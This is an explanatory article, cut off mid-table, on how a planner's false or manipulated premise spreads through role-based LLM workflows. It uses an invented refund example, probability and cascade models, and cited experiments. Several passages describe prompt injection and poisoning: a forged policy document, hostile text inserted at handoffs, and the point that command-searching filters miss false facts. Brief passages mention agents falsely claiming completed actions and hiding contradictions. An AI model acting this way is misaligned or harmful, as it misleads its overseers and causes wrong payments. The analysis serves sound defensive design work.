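# How Errors Spread in Role-Based LLM Workflows When the Planner Is Wrong or Manipulated

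## The roles in a workflow and how a false premise enters the plan

A role-based LLM workflow divides a task among several instances of a large language model (LLM), each with a fixed job. In a common arrangement, a planner interprets the request and splits it into steps, a retriever fetches information, an executor carries out the steps, and a reviewer judges the result. Developers build such systems to write software, answer customers and search for information. Because each role works from text that another role wrote, a false statement near the start can reach the end even if no later role makes a mistake of its own. Researchers disagree about whether the later roles make such an error worse or reduce it.

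Each of the four is an agent, meaning a language model with instructions, a context and often tools. Software runs the model in a loop until its part of the task is done. The context is all the text the model receives before it writes, including messages and documents. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. The model's only sources of information are its training and its context.

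Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the order of the model calls, from agents, which direct their own steps. Role-based systems often combine the two, with the programmer fixing the roles and the model in each role deciding how to do its part. In the simplest workflow in the guide, each model call processes the output of the previous one. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

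### What each role sees

The planner usually has the widest view of the task. In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a planner and an executor for banking, travel, office and chat tasks and published the instructions for both. Their planner receives the user's request, a read-only view of the data and a list of tools it is not allowed to call. Before writing the plan, it can choose to look something up with a single inspection tool, but it cannot ask the user questions. The plan contains the steps, their exact arguments (dates, amounts), the expected outcomes and the checks to run afterwards, so the planner also sets part of the standard for judging the work.

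The executor's view is narrower. Dong and colleagues instruct it to carry out the steps in the given order, to take facts only from tool outputs and to use none of its own knowledge. The last rule guards against hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model makes without anyone having planted it, but it also bars the executor from using its own knowledge to correct an error. The executor prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) similarly requires the executor to follow the plan step by step and to work out from tool outputs any value the plan did not supply. That rule does not tell the executor to check the values that the plan did supply.

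Designers deliberately limit what agents can see. In *AgentX* (2025), the planner has the original request and the full list of stages, and it gives the executor access only to the tools the plan needs. This keeps the executor on task and saves money, but if no step in the plan involves reading a policy, the executor may have no tool for reading one. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) likewise gives each agent only the state information it needs.

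Irrelevant text in the context makes a model's answers worse, which is a reason to give an agent only a summary. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* describes a customer-support system in which one agent reads an order history of more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens with the order's status and purchase date. The same guide describes teams that split planning, execution and review among separate agents and lost context at each handoff. Both observations come from a vendor's experience, not a controlled test, but they describe the same trade-off, in which the summary that keeps an agent focused also removes information that might have contradicted its instructions.

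In some systems, the agents share more information. In *MadAgents* (2026), the planner, the reviewer and the orchestrator (the agent that directs the run as it proceeds) all read one conversation history, which excludes each agent's private reasoning.

Reviewers vary the most. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* places a plan critic before the executor, gives it the user's task, the tool list and the plan, and tells it to approve by default. This is a handoff check, which tests one agent's output before the next agent receives it, whereas an end check tests only the finished result. The reviewer in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) gets the whole conversation history and is told to presume that it contains flaws. Neither reviewer's input includes a document that no earlier agent opened.

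### An invented example: the refund run

In this invented example, a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. The manager asks the system to pay every open refund request that the policy allows. Without opening the policy, the planner writes: "The refund period is 90 days. Fetch the open requests for orders from the last 90 days, refund them, and check that each order is under 90 days old."

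The retriever runs the search and returns 300 orders. It never looks up the policy, because the plan has no step for that. The executor refunds all 300, though only 100 qualify. The reviewer confirms that each order is under 90 days old and approves.

| Role | Receives | Does not receive | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The manager's request, the tool list | The policy, which it could have opened | A plan with a 90-day limit |
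| Retriever | The search step | The manager's request, the policy | 300 orders |
| Executor | The payment step, the 300 orders | The manager's request, the policy | 300 refunds |
| Reviewer | The plan, the orders, the payments | The policy | Approval |

One false sentence led to 200 wrong payments, even though every later role followed its instructions. The setting is fairly realistic, since *Building effective agents* lists refunds among the actions software can carry out in customer support.

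The planner's sentence about 90 days is a false premise, meaning that it is untrue and later steps rely on it. A false premise can be about the world, the task or the state of the work. The retriever adopts the premise by using 90 days as its search limit. A reviewer that wrote "the plan assumes 90 days, and I could not confirm this" would not be adopting the premise, because it would mention it without building on it. The reviewer here took its criteria from the plan, so it checked the work against the same false premise. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) says more generally that a verifier is only as good as its criteria.

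An executor can also ruin a sound plan by departing from it. For this reason, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats the handoff from planner to executor as a separate point of failure, and distinguishes choosing a poor planning method from failing to follow the chosen one. The refund run has the opposite problem, because every role followed the plan. The models in that run are invented, and experiments are needed to show whether real models comply as readily.

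### How the premise gets into the plan

In the version above, the planner had no policy in its context and invented a plausible figure. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, attributes such plans partly to overconfidence. When a planning problem lies beyond what the model knows, it tends to answer in a confident tone. The survey uses "hallucination" more broadly than usual, to include an agent's false claim to have completed an action.

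The planner could also have opened the policy and misread it. Suppose the page allows 30 days for refunds and 90 for exchanges, and the planner copies the wrong number. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in agents, uses the term intrinsic hallucination for content that is unfaithful to the model's input. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures from 55 studies into 36 types, describes a real case of misused evidence. An agent asked for Argentine films returned documentaries and sports clips. The database held the right answer, but the agent's query didn't filter by item type. *SHIELDA* lists outdated memory as a separate type. A planner would make this kind of error if it relied on a 90-day policy it had stored last year, before the shop shortened the period.

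The planner can also misunderstand the task. Suppose the manager asks for "this quarter's refund requests, where they qualify", and the planner takes the quarter, about 90 days, as the qualifying period. The false premise here is about what the manager wants, not what the policy says. Zhou and colleagues describe a music-tutoring agent whose user complains that "this is too slow", which could refer to the playback or to the pace of the lessons. The agent may then write a coherent plan for the wrong goal. A planner that cannot ask questions, like the one in *PEAR*, has to guess which meaning is intended.

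These surveys show that the routes exist, but not how often each one occurs or how often planners cause failures in practice. Only records of failed runs can show those frequencies.

The remaining route is manipulation. A planner is manipulated when someone changes its plan by placing false or hostile content in its input or instructions. In the refund example, someone with access to the shop's shared folder adds a document called "Refund policy, revised", with a letterhead, a recent date and a 90-day limit. This time the planner opens the policy, as it should, and copies the figure. The resulting plan is word for word the same as before, so the retriever, executor and reviewer receive the same text. If they handle it the same way, the shop again makes 200 wrong payments.

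Unlike a planner that invents a figure, a forger chooses the error. The planner might as easily have written 14 days, and the shop would then have paid too few customers and heard complaints. The forger picks 90 to make money, perhaps because some of the 200 orders are the forger's own. The forger can also make the text look ordinary, as Dong and colleagues did in their attacks when they presented a hostile command as an additional requirement from the user or as a step needed for data governance. Their planted content consists of commands, but the forged policy contains only a false statement of fact, so a filter that searches for commands would find nothing in it.

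Looking up a fact is also a less reliable check when the planner has been manipulated. If the planner invented the 90 days, a reviewer that opens the policy will find 30 and can stop the run, but if the figure came from a forged document, the reviewer may open the same forgery and find 90. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction between hallucinations, which arise in the model's reasoning, and poisoning, which corrupts the stored data that an otherwise sound agent relies on for facts.

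Hostile text can also enter a workflow outside the documents that the planner reads. Dong and colleagues tested insertion into the planner's initial input, the planner's message to the executor, the executor's report back, and the standing instructions of either agent. If an attacker changed 30 to 90 in the planner's message, the executor would have no way to detect the change, even though the planner's original figure was right. Altered standing instructions would affect every later run until someone noticed.

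### Persistence, accumulation and amplification

The refund run repeats one error, the 90-day limit, in the plan, the retriever's search, the executor's list of payments and the reviewer's test. Persistence means that an error survives from step to step in this way.

Errors accumulate when successive steps introduce new, separate errors. Suppose the retriever also misses some orders from abroad, and the executor pays ten eligible customers twice. The run now has three errors, and correcting the plan to 30 days would fix only one of them.

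Amplification is growth in the claims, actions or damage that depend on one error. The planner's sentence leads to 200 ineligible orders in a list and then to 200 payments. If the executor also writes to the customers, it leads to 200 messages announcing a policy the shop does not have. If the workflow were run again with the sentence corrected, none of these would occur, but the ten double payments still would.

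An error can persist without growing. If all 300 orders had been under 30 days old, the 90-day limit would have passed through every role and cost the shop nothing. An error can also shrink as later agents correct, soften or drop it, which is called attenuation. This would happen if the executor noticed a conflicting date and held back 150 of the 200 wrong payments.

Researchers often blur these terms. Lin and colleagues describe hallucinations that "propagate and accumulate over time". Zhou and colleagues define error propagation through errors that accumulate or compound, but in their example, an image detector labels a tomato as an apple and the planner acts on the label. This is persistence, because no second error occurs. The difference matters when repairing a system, because a more accurate retriever would find the missing foreign orders but would not affect the 200 payments.

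### One-way and looping workflows

In the refund run, the planner passes its plan to the later roles and receives no results back. In other designs, results return to the planner, which can then revise the plan. The sample code in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) has a fixed link from planner to executor and a conditional link out of the executor. A designer can use a conditional link like this to send a run back for replanning.

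Lin and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the user's intention as the agent has inferred it, and let $b_t$ be the agent's belief state at step $t$, its current picture of the situation. A planner that fixes all its subtasks in advance computes

$$\{\mathcal{I}_t\}_{t=0}^{n} = \text{Pre-decompose}(b_0, \mathcal{I}),$$

and a planner that chooses each subtask as it goes computes

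$$\mathcal{I}_t = \text{Dyn-decompose}(b_t, \mathcal{I}).$$

The first formula contains only $b_0$, the agent's initial beliefs, so nothing learned later can change the subtasks. The second takes in new observations through $b_t$, but both use the same inferred intention $\mathcal{I}$, which in this scheme the agent works out once, before the loop begins. A loop of this form can therefore correct a false belief about the refund period, but it has no step for correcting a misreading of the manager's request.

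A planner needs contrary evidence to correct a false belief. Suppose each order record has a "refundable until" date, set to 30 days after purchase. In the one-way workflow, the planner has already finished when the retriever passes the 300 records to an executor instructed to pay. In a looping workflow, the records return to the planner before any payment. Because 200 of the dates have passed, the planner has evidence that its limit is wrong and can rewrite it. If the retriever returns a summary with only order numbers and purchase dates, nothing in it contradicts the plan. If the results return only after the executor has paid, the revised plan can at best recover the money.

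Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which an outside system did reject a faulty step. They asked AutoPR, an open-source coding agent, to add a reviewer to a proposed code change. AutoPR planned to edit a protected automation file, and the hosting site GitHub rejected the edit for lack of permission. Retrying could not have helped, because the plan itself was wrong. The researchers traced the error to the plan by hand, following the file name in the error message back through the logs. This was one staged case, and the tracing worked because the message named the file. A payment system that accepts every refund sends no such message, so the planner in the refund run would see only that 300 payments had gone through.

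Which agent receives the reviewer's feedback also affects which errors get fixed. In the generator–verifier pattern that Anthropic describes, rejected work goes back with feedback to the agent that produced it. If a reviewer returns faulty refunds only to the executor, the executor can correct a double payment, but the 90-day limit stays in the plan.

The executor's report to the planner can carry hostile text as easily as corrections, and Dong and colleagues tested it as one of their insertion points. In the shop, a customer could write "refund period extended to 90 days" in the notes on an order. A planner that began with the correct 30 days would receive the note along with the results and could change its plan to use 90 days.

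## Mathematical models of an error moving through a chain of agents

The refund run showed one error moving through four roles. Mathematical models describe the same process with probabilities, such as the chance that a workflow finishes without any error or the chance that a planner's false premise remains at the end. The best-known formula covers only the first of these.

### The serial model

Suppose a workflow has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$. Suppose also that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the result is right only if every step is right. Then

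$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

If each step has a 95% chance of success, a four-step chain succeeds 81% of the time and a ten-step chain 60%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that even at 99% per step, the chain's chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the chance of success over $n$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon = 1-p$ is the error rate per step, and that this is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With a 5% error rate, a 20-step chain therefore has at most a 37% chance of success.

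Step failures in real workflows are rarely independent. For a ten-step chain in which each step succeeds 95% of the time, the serial model assumes independence and gives a 60% success rate. If every failure comes from one shared cause, such as a corrupted order file that all the roles read, the steps fail together and the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the ten 5% risks add up and the chain succeeds 50% of the time.

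*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) avoids this assumption by using the chain rule of probability. It multiplies the probabilities $p_k$ that step $k$ succeeds, given that all earlier steps did. The chain rule always holds, but because every factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, the product doesn't describe what later agents do with an error.

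The serial model also counts an inherited error as a new one. In the refund run, all four outputs rely on the 90-day limit. If four agents each made independent errors 5% of the time, all four would be wrong in about six runs per million. If the planner erred 5% of the time and the later agents followed its plan, all four would be wrong in one run in 20. A developer who scored each output against the true policy would count four failures and might replace four agents, although only the planner made a mistake.

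Correction is missing too. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures what happens when one more model call processes an existing answer. The correction rate $c$ is the share of wrong answers that the call makes right, and the corruption rate $\gamma$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a fraction $a$ of the answers was right before the call, the fraction afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-\gamma) + (1-a)c.$$

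In one pairing of two models, the extra call corrected 263 wrong answers and corrupted 10 right ones. If the correction rate $c$ and the corruption rate $\gamma$ stay constant over many calls, accuracy settles at $c/(c+\gamma)$. With 20% correction and 5% corruption, it settles at 80%. The serial model is the special case in which $c = 0$, so accuracy falls to zero. Constant rates are a simplifying assumption, because the paper defines them for a particular call on particular tasks, and they may differ at the next call.

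Wang and colleagues distinguish errors that an agent can still repair from failures that no one can undo. At each step in their model, a clean run picks up an error with probability $q$, and a run with an error recovers with probability $r$ or fails permanently with probability $b$. With $q$ at 3% and $b$ at 5%, raising $r$ from 0 to 25% increases the chance of getting through 100 steps without permanent failure from about 10% to about 60%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. In the refund run, the payment itself would be the permanent failure, so only corrections made before the executor pays would count towards $r$.

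Very long chains can succeed if agents catch errors as they go. Wang and colleagues cite a system that sustained a million-step task with local error detection and voting. An earlier error can also make later ones more likely, which a constant $p$ cannot represent. Wang and colleagues also cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may come from task difficulty, since a hard task would cause both the first failure and the later ones.

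### The survival of one planner error

To follow a single false premise, suppose the planner has already written it and $k$ agents come after. Let $c_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ corrects the premise, given that it is still there when agent $i$ receives it. The premise survives to the end with probability

$$P(\text{survives}) = (1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_k).$$

If three later agents each correct the planner's false premise 20% of the time, it survives 51% of the time. If each corrects it half the time, it survives 12.5% of the time. The refund run is closer to a case where the retriever has no chance of noticing, the executor has a 10% chance because a date on an order might look odd, and the reviewer has a 30% chance. The premise then survives 63% of the time. Adding reviewers who can see only the plan doesn't lower that rate, because each one multiplies it by 1.

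Each agent added to a chain can correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. Suppose the planner is right in 95 runs out of 100, and an added agent corrects 20% of wrong plans and spoils 5% of right ones. The agent corrects one plan and spoils almost five, so accuracy drops from 95% to about 91%. If the planner were right in only 50 runs, the same agent would raise accuracy from 50% to 57.5%. Whether later agents reduce errors therefore depends partly on the planner's accuracy.

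The condition "given that it is still there" greatly changes the product. Suppose half of all planner errors are obvious, and each later agent catches 80% of the obvious errors that reach it. The other half are invisible because no agent has the document that would expose them. Any one agent, tested alone, would catch 40% of errors. Multiplying the survival rates of three such agents as if they were independent predicts that 22% of errors survive. The actual figure is 50%, because the invisible errors all survive and the three checks remove almost all the obvious ones. The first agent catches 40% of the errors it receives, the second 13% and the third only 3%. The second and third agents are as capable as the first, but most of the errors that reach them are ones that none of the three can detect.

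### When following the planner is reasonable

An executor that follows a false plan may still have acted sensibly on what it knew. Suppose the planner's premises are true 95% of the time, and the executor finds evidence against one of them, such as an order date that conflicts with the refund period. Suppose this kind of evidence correctly indicates whether a premise is true 80% of the time, for true and false premises alike.

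In 1,000 such runs, the planner is right in 950, and the evidence wrongly contradicts it in 190 of those. It is wrong in 50, and the evidence rightly contradicts it in 40. The executor therefore sees contrary evidence in 230 runs, and the planner is right in 190 of them. With $\pi$ for the planner's reliability and $v$ for the evidence's, Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{premise true} \mid \text{contrary evidence}) = \frac{\pi(1-v)}{\pi(1-v) + (1-\pi)v} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83.$$

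This probability is above one half whenever $\pi$ is greater than $v$, so an executor that has to choose between the two sources should trust the more reliable one. In this example, a second independent piece of contrary evidence of the same quality would lower the probability to 54%, and a third would lower it to 23%, so it takes three pieces of evidence to outweigh the planner.

The executor often has a third option, which is to stop and check. A 17% chance that the premise is false matters when the action is expensive. If a false premise would lead to 200 wrong payments of $50 each, the expected loss from going ahead is about $1,740, while checking the policy takes almost no effort. The executor can reasonably treat the premise as probably true and still look up the rule before paying.

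The 95% figure comes from the planner's ordinary record, so it does not account for manipulation. Let $m$ be the probability that someone has manipulated the planner, and assume that a manipulated premise is always false. The premise is then true with probability $0.95(1-m)$ before the executor considers its own evidence. Once $m$ exceeds about 16%, this probability falls below 80%, and the executor should trust the evidence over the plan. At $m = 20\%$, a premise that the evidence contradicts has a 44% chance of being true, compared with 83% without manipulation.

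A manipulation rate of 16% is plausible for some kinds of plan even when the overall rate is much lower, because attackers choose what to falsify. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 come from manipulated planners and all 10 set an unusually long refund period, as do 20 honest plans. A plan with a long refund period then has a one-in-three chance of being manipulated, even though the overall rate is 1%. If 19 of the 20 honest plans are correct, contrary evidence reduces the chance that the long refund period is correct to 30%.

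This reversal helps an executor only if its evidence comes from a source the attacker did not reach. If the executor treated a second reading of the same forged policy as independent confirmation, its confidence would rise from 95% to almost 99%, when it should stay at 95%.

### Information cascades

Economists have studied the same kind of deference among people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action does not depend on their private information. The executor above is in a cascade because it would follow the plan whether or not its evidence agreed, so a reviewer who sees only its action learns nothing about that evidence.

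In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability $p$ and can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals. The first person follows their own signal. If the second person's signal conflicts with the first person's choice, the two cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. If the first two make the same choice, the third person copies them regardless of their own signal, and so does everyone after, because they are in the same position as the third.

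When each signal is 80% accurate, the paper's formulas imply that about 14% of cascades settle on the wrong choice, however many people join. The majority of 11 such signals would be wrong only about 1% of the time, so the group has the information it needs but never uses most of it.

A workflow with a strong planner matches a special case in the paper, in which the person with the most accurate signal decides first and everyone else follows, so the cascade begins immediately. If the planner is right 95% of the time and the agents after it have evidence that is 80% reliable, the whole system is also right 95% of the time. If three later agents instead pooled their independent evidence and overruled the planner only when all three disagreed with it, the system would be right about 97% of the time. The paper also proves that when everyone after the first person has equally accurate signals,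 everyone from the third person onwards does better if the first person's signal is slightly less accurate than the others' than if it is slightly more accurate. When the first person is slightly less accurate, the second person uses their own signal and so reveals it to the rest.

Cascades can also break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when everyone's signals are equally accurate, a single public signal slightly weaker than one person's private information can make people use their own signals again. A cascade behind a strong planner is harder to break. In the 95% and 80% example, a public warning would have to be at least 83% reliable before the executor's own evidence could change its decision. A well-informed person late in the sequence can also break a cascade, so the paper suggests that a group may do better if its best-informed people decide last. For a workflow, this means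 giving the reviewer better evidence than the planner had, such as the policy itself.

What agents pass on matters as much as their order. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only earlier actions with people who also see the signals behind them. When people can see the signals, information keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right choice, but when they see only the actions, the group's accuracy stops improving beyond a certain point. A planner that writes "the limit is 90 days" passes on only an action. If it writes "I assumed 90 days and did not open the policy", it also passes on how weak its evidence was.

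The analogy with workflows is limited because many agents, like the retriever in the refund run, have no private evidence to ignore and simply pass the error along. The theory also assumes careful reasoners with independent signals, but several roles may run on the same model and share its mistakes.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested whether language models herd, meaning that they copy a crowd's choices. They gave 13 models the titles and lyrics of 48 unfamiliar songs. For each model they ran 12,960 agents in 17 groups, and the agents in each group recommended songs one after another. Only some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts shifted the models' recommendations away from their independent choices about nine times as much as it had shifted people's in an earlier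 experiment with a similar design. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the shift was about four times as large as in people. More capable models herded less. The comparison with people is rough because the songs and the task differed. Recommending songs is also a matter of taste, so the experiment does not show that models would copy a planner against factual evidence.

### The propagation model in *From Spark to Fire*

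The formulas so far describe agents in a line. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models any arrangement of agents, including ones that exchange messages repeatedly. Its model resembles those used for infectious disease and tracks a single false claim. Each agent $i$ has an adoption probability $s_i(t)$, the chance that its output at round $t$ relies on the claim. The average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents is the error's coverage, $S(t)$.

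The update from one round to the next is

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, through forgetting, self-correction or outside verification. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the chance that one message relying on the claim causes its reader to adopt it. The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers agents that did not hold it and adopted it from at least one message.

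For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.6 and an executor that has not adopted the claim reads output from the planner and the retriever. The planner has adopted the claim, and the retriever has adopted it with probability 0.5. The planner fails to pass the claim on with probability $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and the retriever fails with probability $1 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Both fail with probability $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, so the executor adopts the claim with probability 0.72.

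To find out when a small error grows, Xie and colleagues simplify the equation for the early stage, when few agents have adopted the claim:

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Here $\mathbf{s}(t)$ lists all the adoption probabilities, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $A$ is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The growth depends on the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. It measures how fast the number of possible message routes multiplies, in the long run, as routes get longer. The error grows if $(1-\delta) + \beta\rho(A) > 1$, which simplifies to

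$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Xie and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\delta$ to experiments with five agents in four arrangements. The second-to-last column of the table below compares their fitted values with each arrangement's spectral radius.

| Arrangement | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | $\rho(A)$ | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised: a hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
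| Layered: a one-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Layered, with some random links backwards | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73, depending on the links | 0 to 1.47 | 0.82 |
| Decentralised: every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but the experiment was narrow. Each arrangement had 20 trials of five rounds, so each fit adjusted two parameters to match four points on a curve. The "error" was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly. A $\beta$ of 0.92 therefore measures how readily models copied a string of characters, which is easier than accepting a false refund policy as true. The fitting procedure also started every agent at the same level of infection instead of placing the codeword at one agent, so 0.92 is not a direct measurement of a single handoff.

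The same researchers later fitted the model to records of attacks that used meaningful false claims. The fitted $\beta$ was 0.985 for LangChain and 0.593 for MetaGPT, although both were arranged as chains, so the arrangement alone evidently does not determine how readily a claim spreads. Xie and colleagues describe their threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. They also planted errors in six working frameworks, and those experiments provide more direct evidence than the fitted curves.

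Using a single $\beta$ for all agents and claims is also a strong assumption. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) asked a small model thousands of times whether it would share a political post that some of its contacts had already shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When 1 of 3 had, it shared one of the four posts 82% of the time and each of the others at most 23%.

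In Xie and colleagues' model, only messages that carry the claim affect an agent, so two such messages have the same effect whether the agent reads two messages in total or ten. Baumann and Starnini could predict how far a post would spread only when they used responses measured for that post and the right number of contacts. Their agents played users of an imaginary social network trying to maximise engagement, and an executor told to obey a plan may respond quite differently. Even so, the results suggest measuring $\beta$ separately for each role and kind of claim.

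### A one-way chain never meets the threshold

The layered row of the table seems to contradict the criterion. In a strict one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. With five agents, no message route is longer than four steps, so routes cannot keep multiplying and $\rho(A)$ is exactly 0. Meeting the threshold would then require $0 > \delta$, which is impossible. According to the criterion, an error in a chain should never be amplified, yet coverage in the experiment reached 92%.

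The update equation allows this. If the first agent holds the claim, each handoff passes it on with probability 0.92, and no agent drops it, the claim reaches the fifth agent in a single pass with probability $0.92^4$, or about 72%. This is the earlier survival product with a correction probability of 8% at each handoff. Further rounds would only give each agent more chances to adopt the claim.

The threshold shows whether an error would keep growing if the agents exchanged messages indefinitely. In a one-way chain, nobody sends the claim back to the first agent, so that agent cannot pick it up again after dropping it, and the claim eventually fades from the rest of the chain. With a recovery rate of 0.005, however, the first agent would take about 140 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped the claim, and the workflow finishes long before that. A designer who relied on the threshold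 would therefore conclude that the chain is safe, even though a planner error can pass through every agent.

### What the threshold means for replanning and review rounds

The threshold becomes informative once messages can return to an earlier agent. If the last of the five agents reports back to the first, the chain becomes a ring, $\rho(A)$ rises from 0 to 1, and the condition becomes $\beta > \delta$. The condition loosens to $\beta > \delta/2$ for a hub with four two-way links, and to $\beta > \delta/4$ for a group of five agents who all read each other's messages.

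Suppose a planner starts with a false premise, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$. If it sends messages to an executor but receives none back, its chance of still holding the premise falls by a fifth each round, to about 11% after ten rounds. If the executor also reports back, the planner can drop the premise and then read it again in the executor's report. In the model, both agents' adoption probabilities then settle at $1 - \delta/\beta$, or 60%. The premise now appears in both agents' work, although it came only from the planner.

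Feedback can also carry corrections, such as the "refundable until" dates on the order records, which the model represents as a higher $\delta$. Raising $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.6 in the same example puts the pair below the threshold, and the premise dies out. In this model, a review round therefore adds a route by which the error can return but may also raise the rate of correction. A reviewer that takes its criteria from the plan adds the route but little correction, while one that opens an authentic copy of the policy is far more likely to reduce the error.

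Many workflows cap review at two or three rounds, too few for the long-run threshold to apply. For these, it is more useful to list every call in order and apply the survival product. If three agents each correct the premise 20% of the time, it survives one pass 51% of the time and two passes 26% of the time. The 26% figure assumes that each agent is still 20% likely to correct the premise after missing it on the first pass. That is unlikely if the agent rereads the same plan with the same instructions and no new documents.

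## Experiments on why a model accepts a premise it is given

In the refund run, the executor paid 200 ineligible customers because it had a plan to pay them and no policy to check the plan against. A model may also accept a false premise because an instruction or question presupposes it, because other agents agree on it, or because the model's context already contains errors. Experimenters separate these reasons by changing one condition and keeping the rest fixed. Most experiments test a single model answering questions and only a few include a handoff, so some results apply to an executor better than others.

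### Evidence that an agent lacks, leaves unopened or ignores

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows and ran each one with ten recent models. In one workflow, a customer asks for an 18% discount. A finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to agree, but the pricing committee, which has to decide, has never seen the request. Only the first of six agents reads the meeting transcript. Its summary left out the manager's hedging in 137 of 146 cases, and the later agents had no other source for it. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval.

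The later agents could not have known what the manager said, but they sometimes had other evidence that something was wrong. In 50 runs, the agent that combined the documents received two that contradicted each other about the discount. It chose the more definite version in 41 of those runs and never reported the contradiction. When the workflow supplied the missing fact by automatically asking the committee about its decision, 7 of 30 emails were still wrong, compared with 9 of 30 in the ordinary version. Agents didn't always use the committee's reply to correct documents they had already written.

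In another workflow, a colleague wrongly blames a supplier for a payments outage, and a reviewer has to publish the cause. The reviewer can open five records, including logs that point to an internal change. Across 480 runs, reviewers opened at least one of the decisive records in 438 and blamed the supplier in only 2 of those. In the 42 runs where they opened none of them, they blamed the supplier 37 times. The models chose whether to look, so part of this gap may exist because models that were already suspicious were more likely to do so.

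Models also fail to ask relevant questions. In a workflow about confidential records, a specialist agent could ask who wanted the information and what that person was allowed to see. It asked neither question in any of the 90 runs, and in 70 of them restricted information reached someone who lacked permission to see it. Agents have even less reason to check when an error is plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

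Some agents have the relevant fact in their context and still don't use it. In a customer-service workflow, several agents could each pay a customer up to $20, but the company capped the total at $40 per quarter. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In about two thirds of those 48, the agent that broke the cap could see the total already paid. However, only 6 of the 48 agents had searched the policy, and an agent that doesn't know the limit can't tell from the total whether another payment would exceed it.

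These failures need different remedies. If the executor cannot see the refund policy, it needs access to it. If it can open the policy but doesn't, the workflow needs a step that requires it to. If it has read "30 days" and still pays under a 90-day plan, the workflow needs a check that compares the two figures and stops on a conflict, because more documents won't help.

### Plans and progress reports that a model treats as settled

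*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how an executor responds to a bad plan. It covers 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, using four models and eight variations of the plan in the agent's instructions. The agent fixed more software faults with the standard plan than with no plan, and periodic reminders of the plan could help further. However, it did worse with a poor plan than with none. The models evidently could not just ignore bad instructions and fall back on their own way of working. The poor plans in this study were poor procedures, though, rather than sound procedures based on a false fact.

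A model may also accept a false claim that work has been finished. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped an agent partway through a task and let another model continue from the agent's history. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, they stopped the agent just after it changed a database. They independently varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the change was really in the database. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the whole task.

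| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
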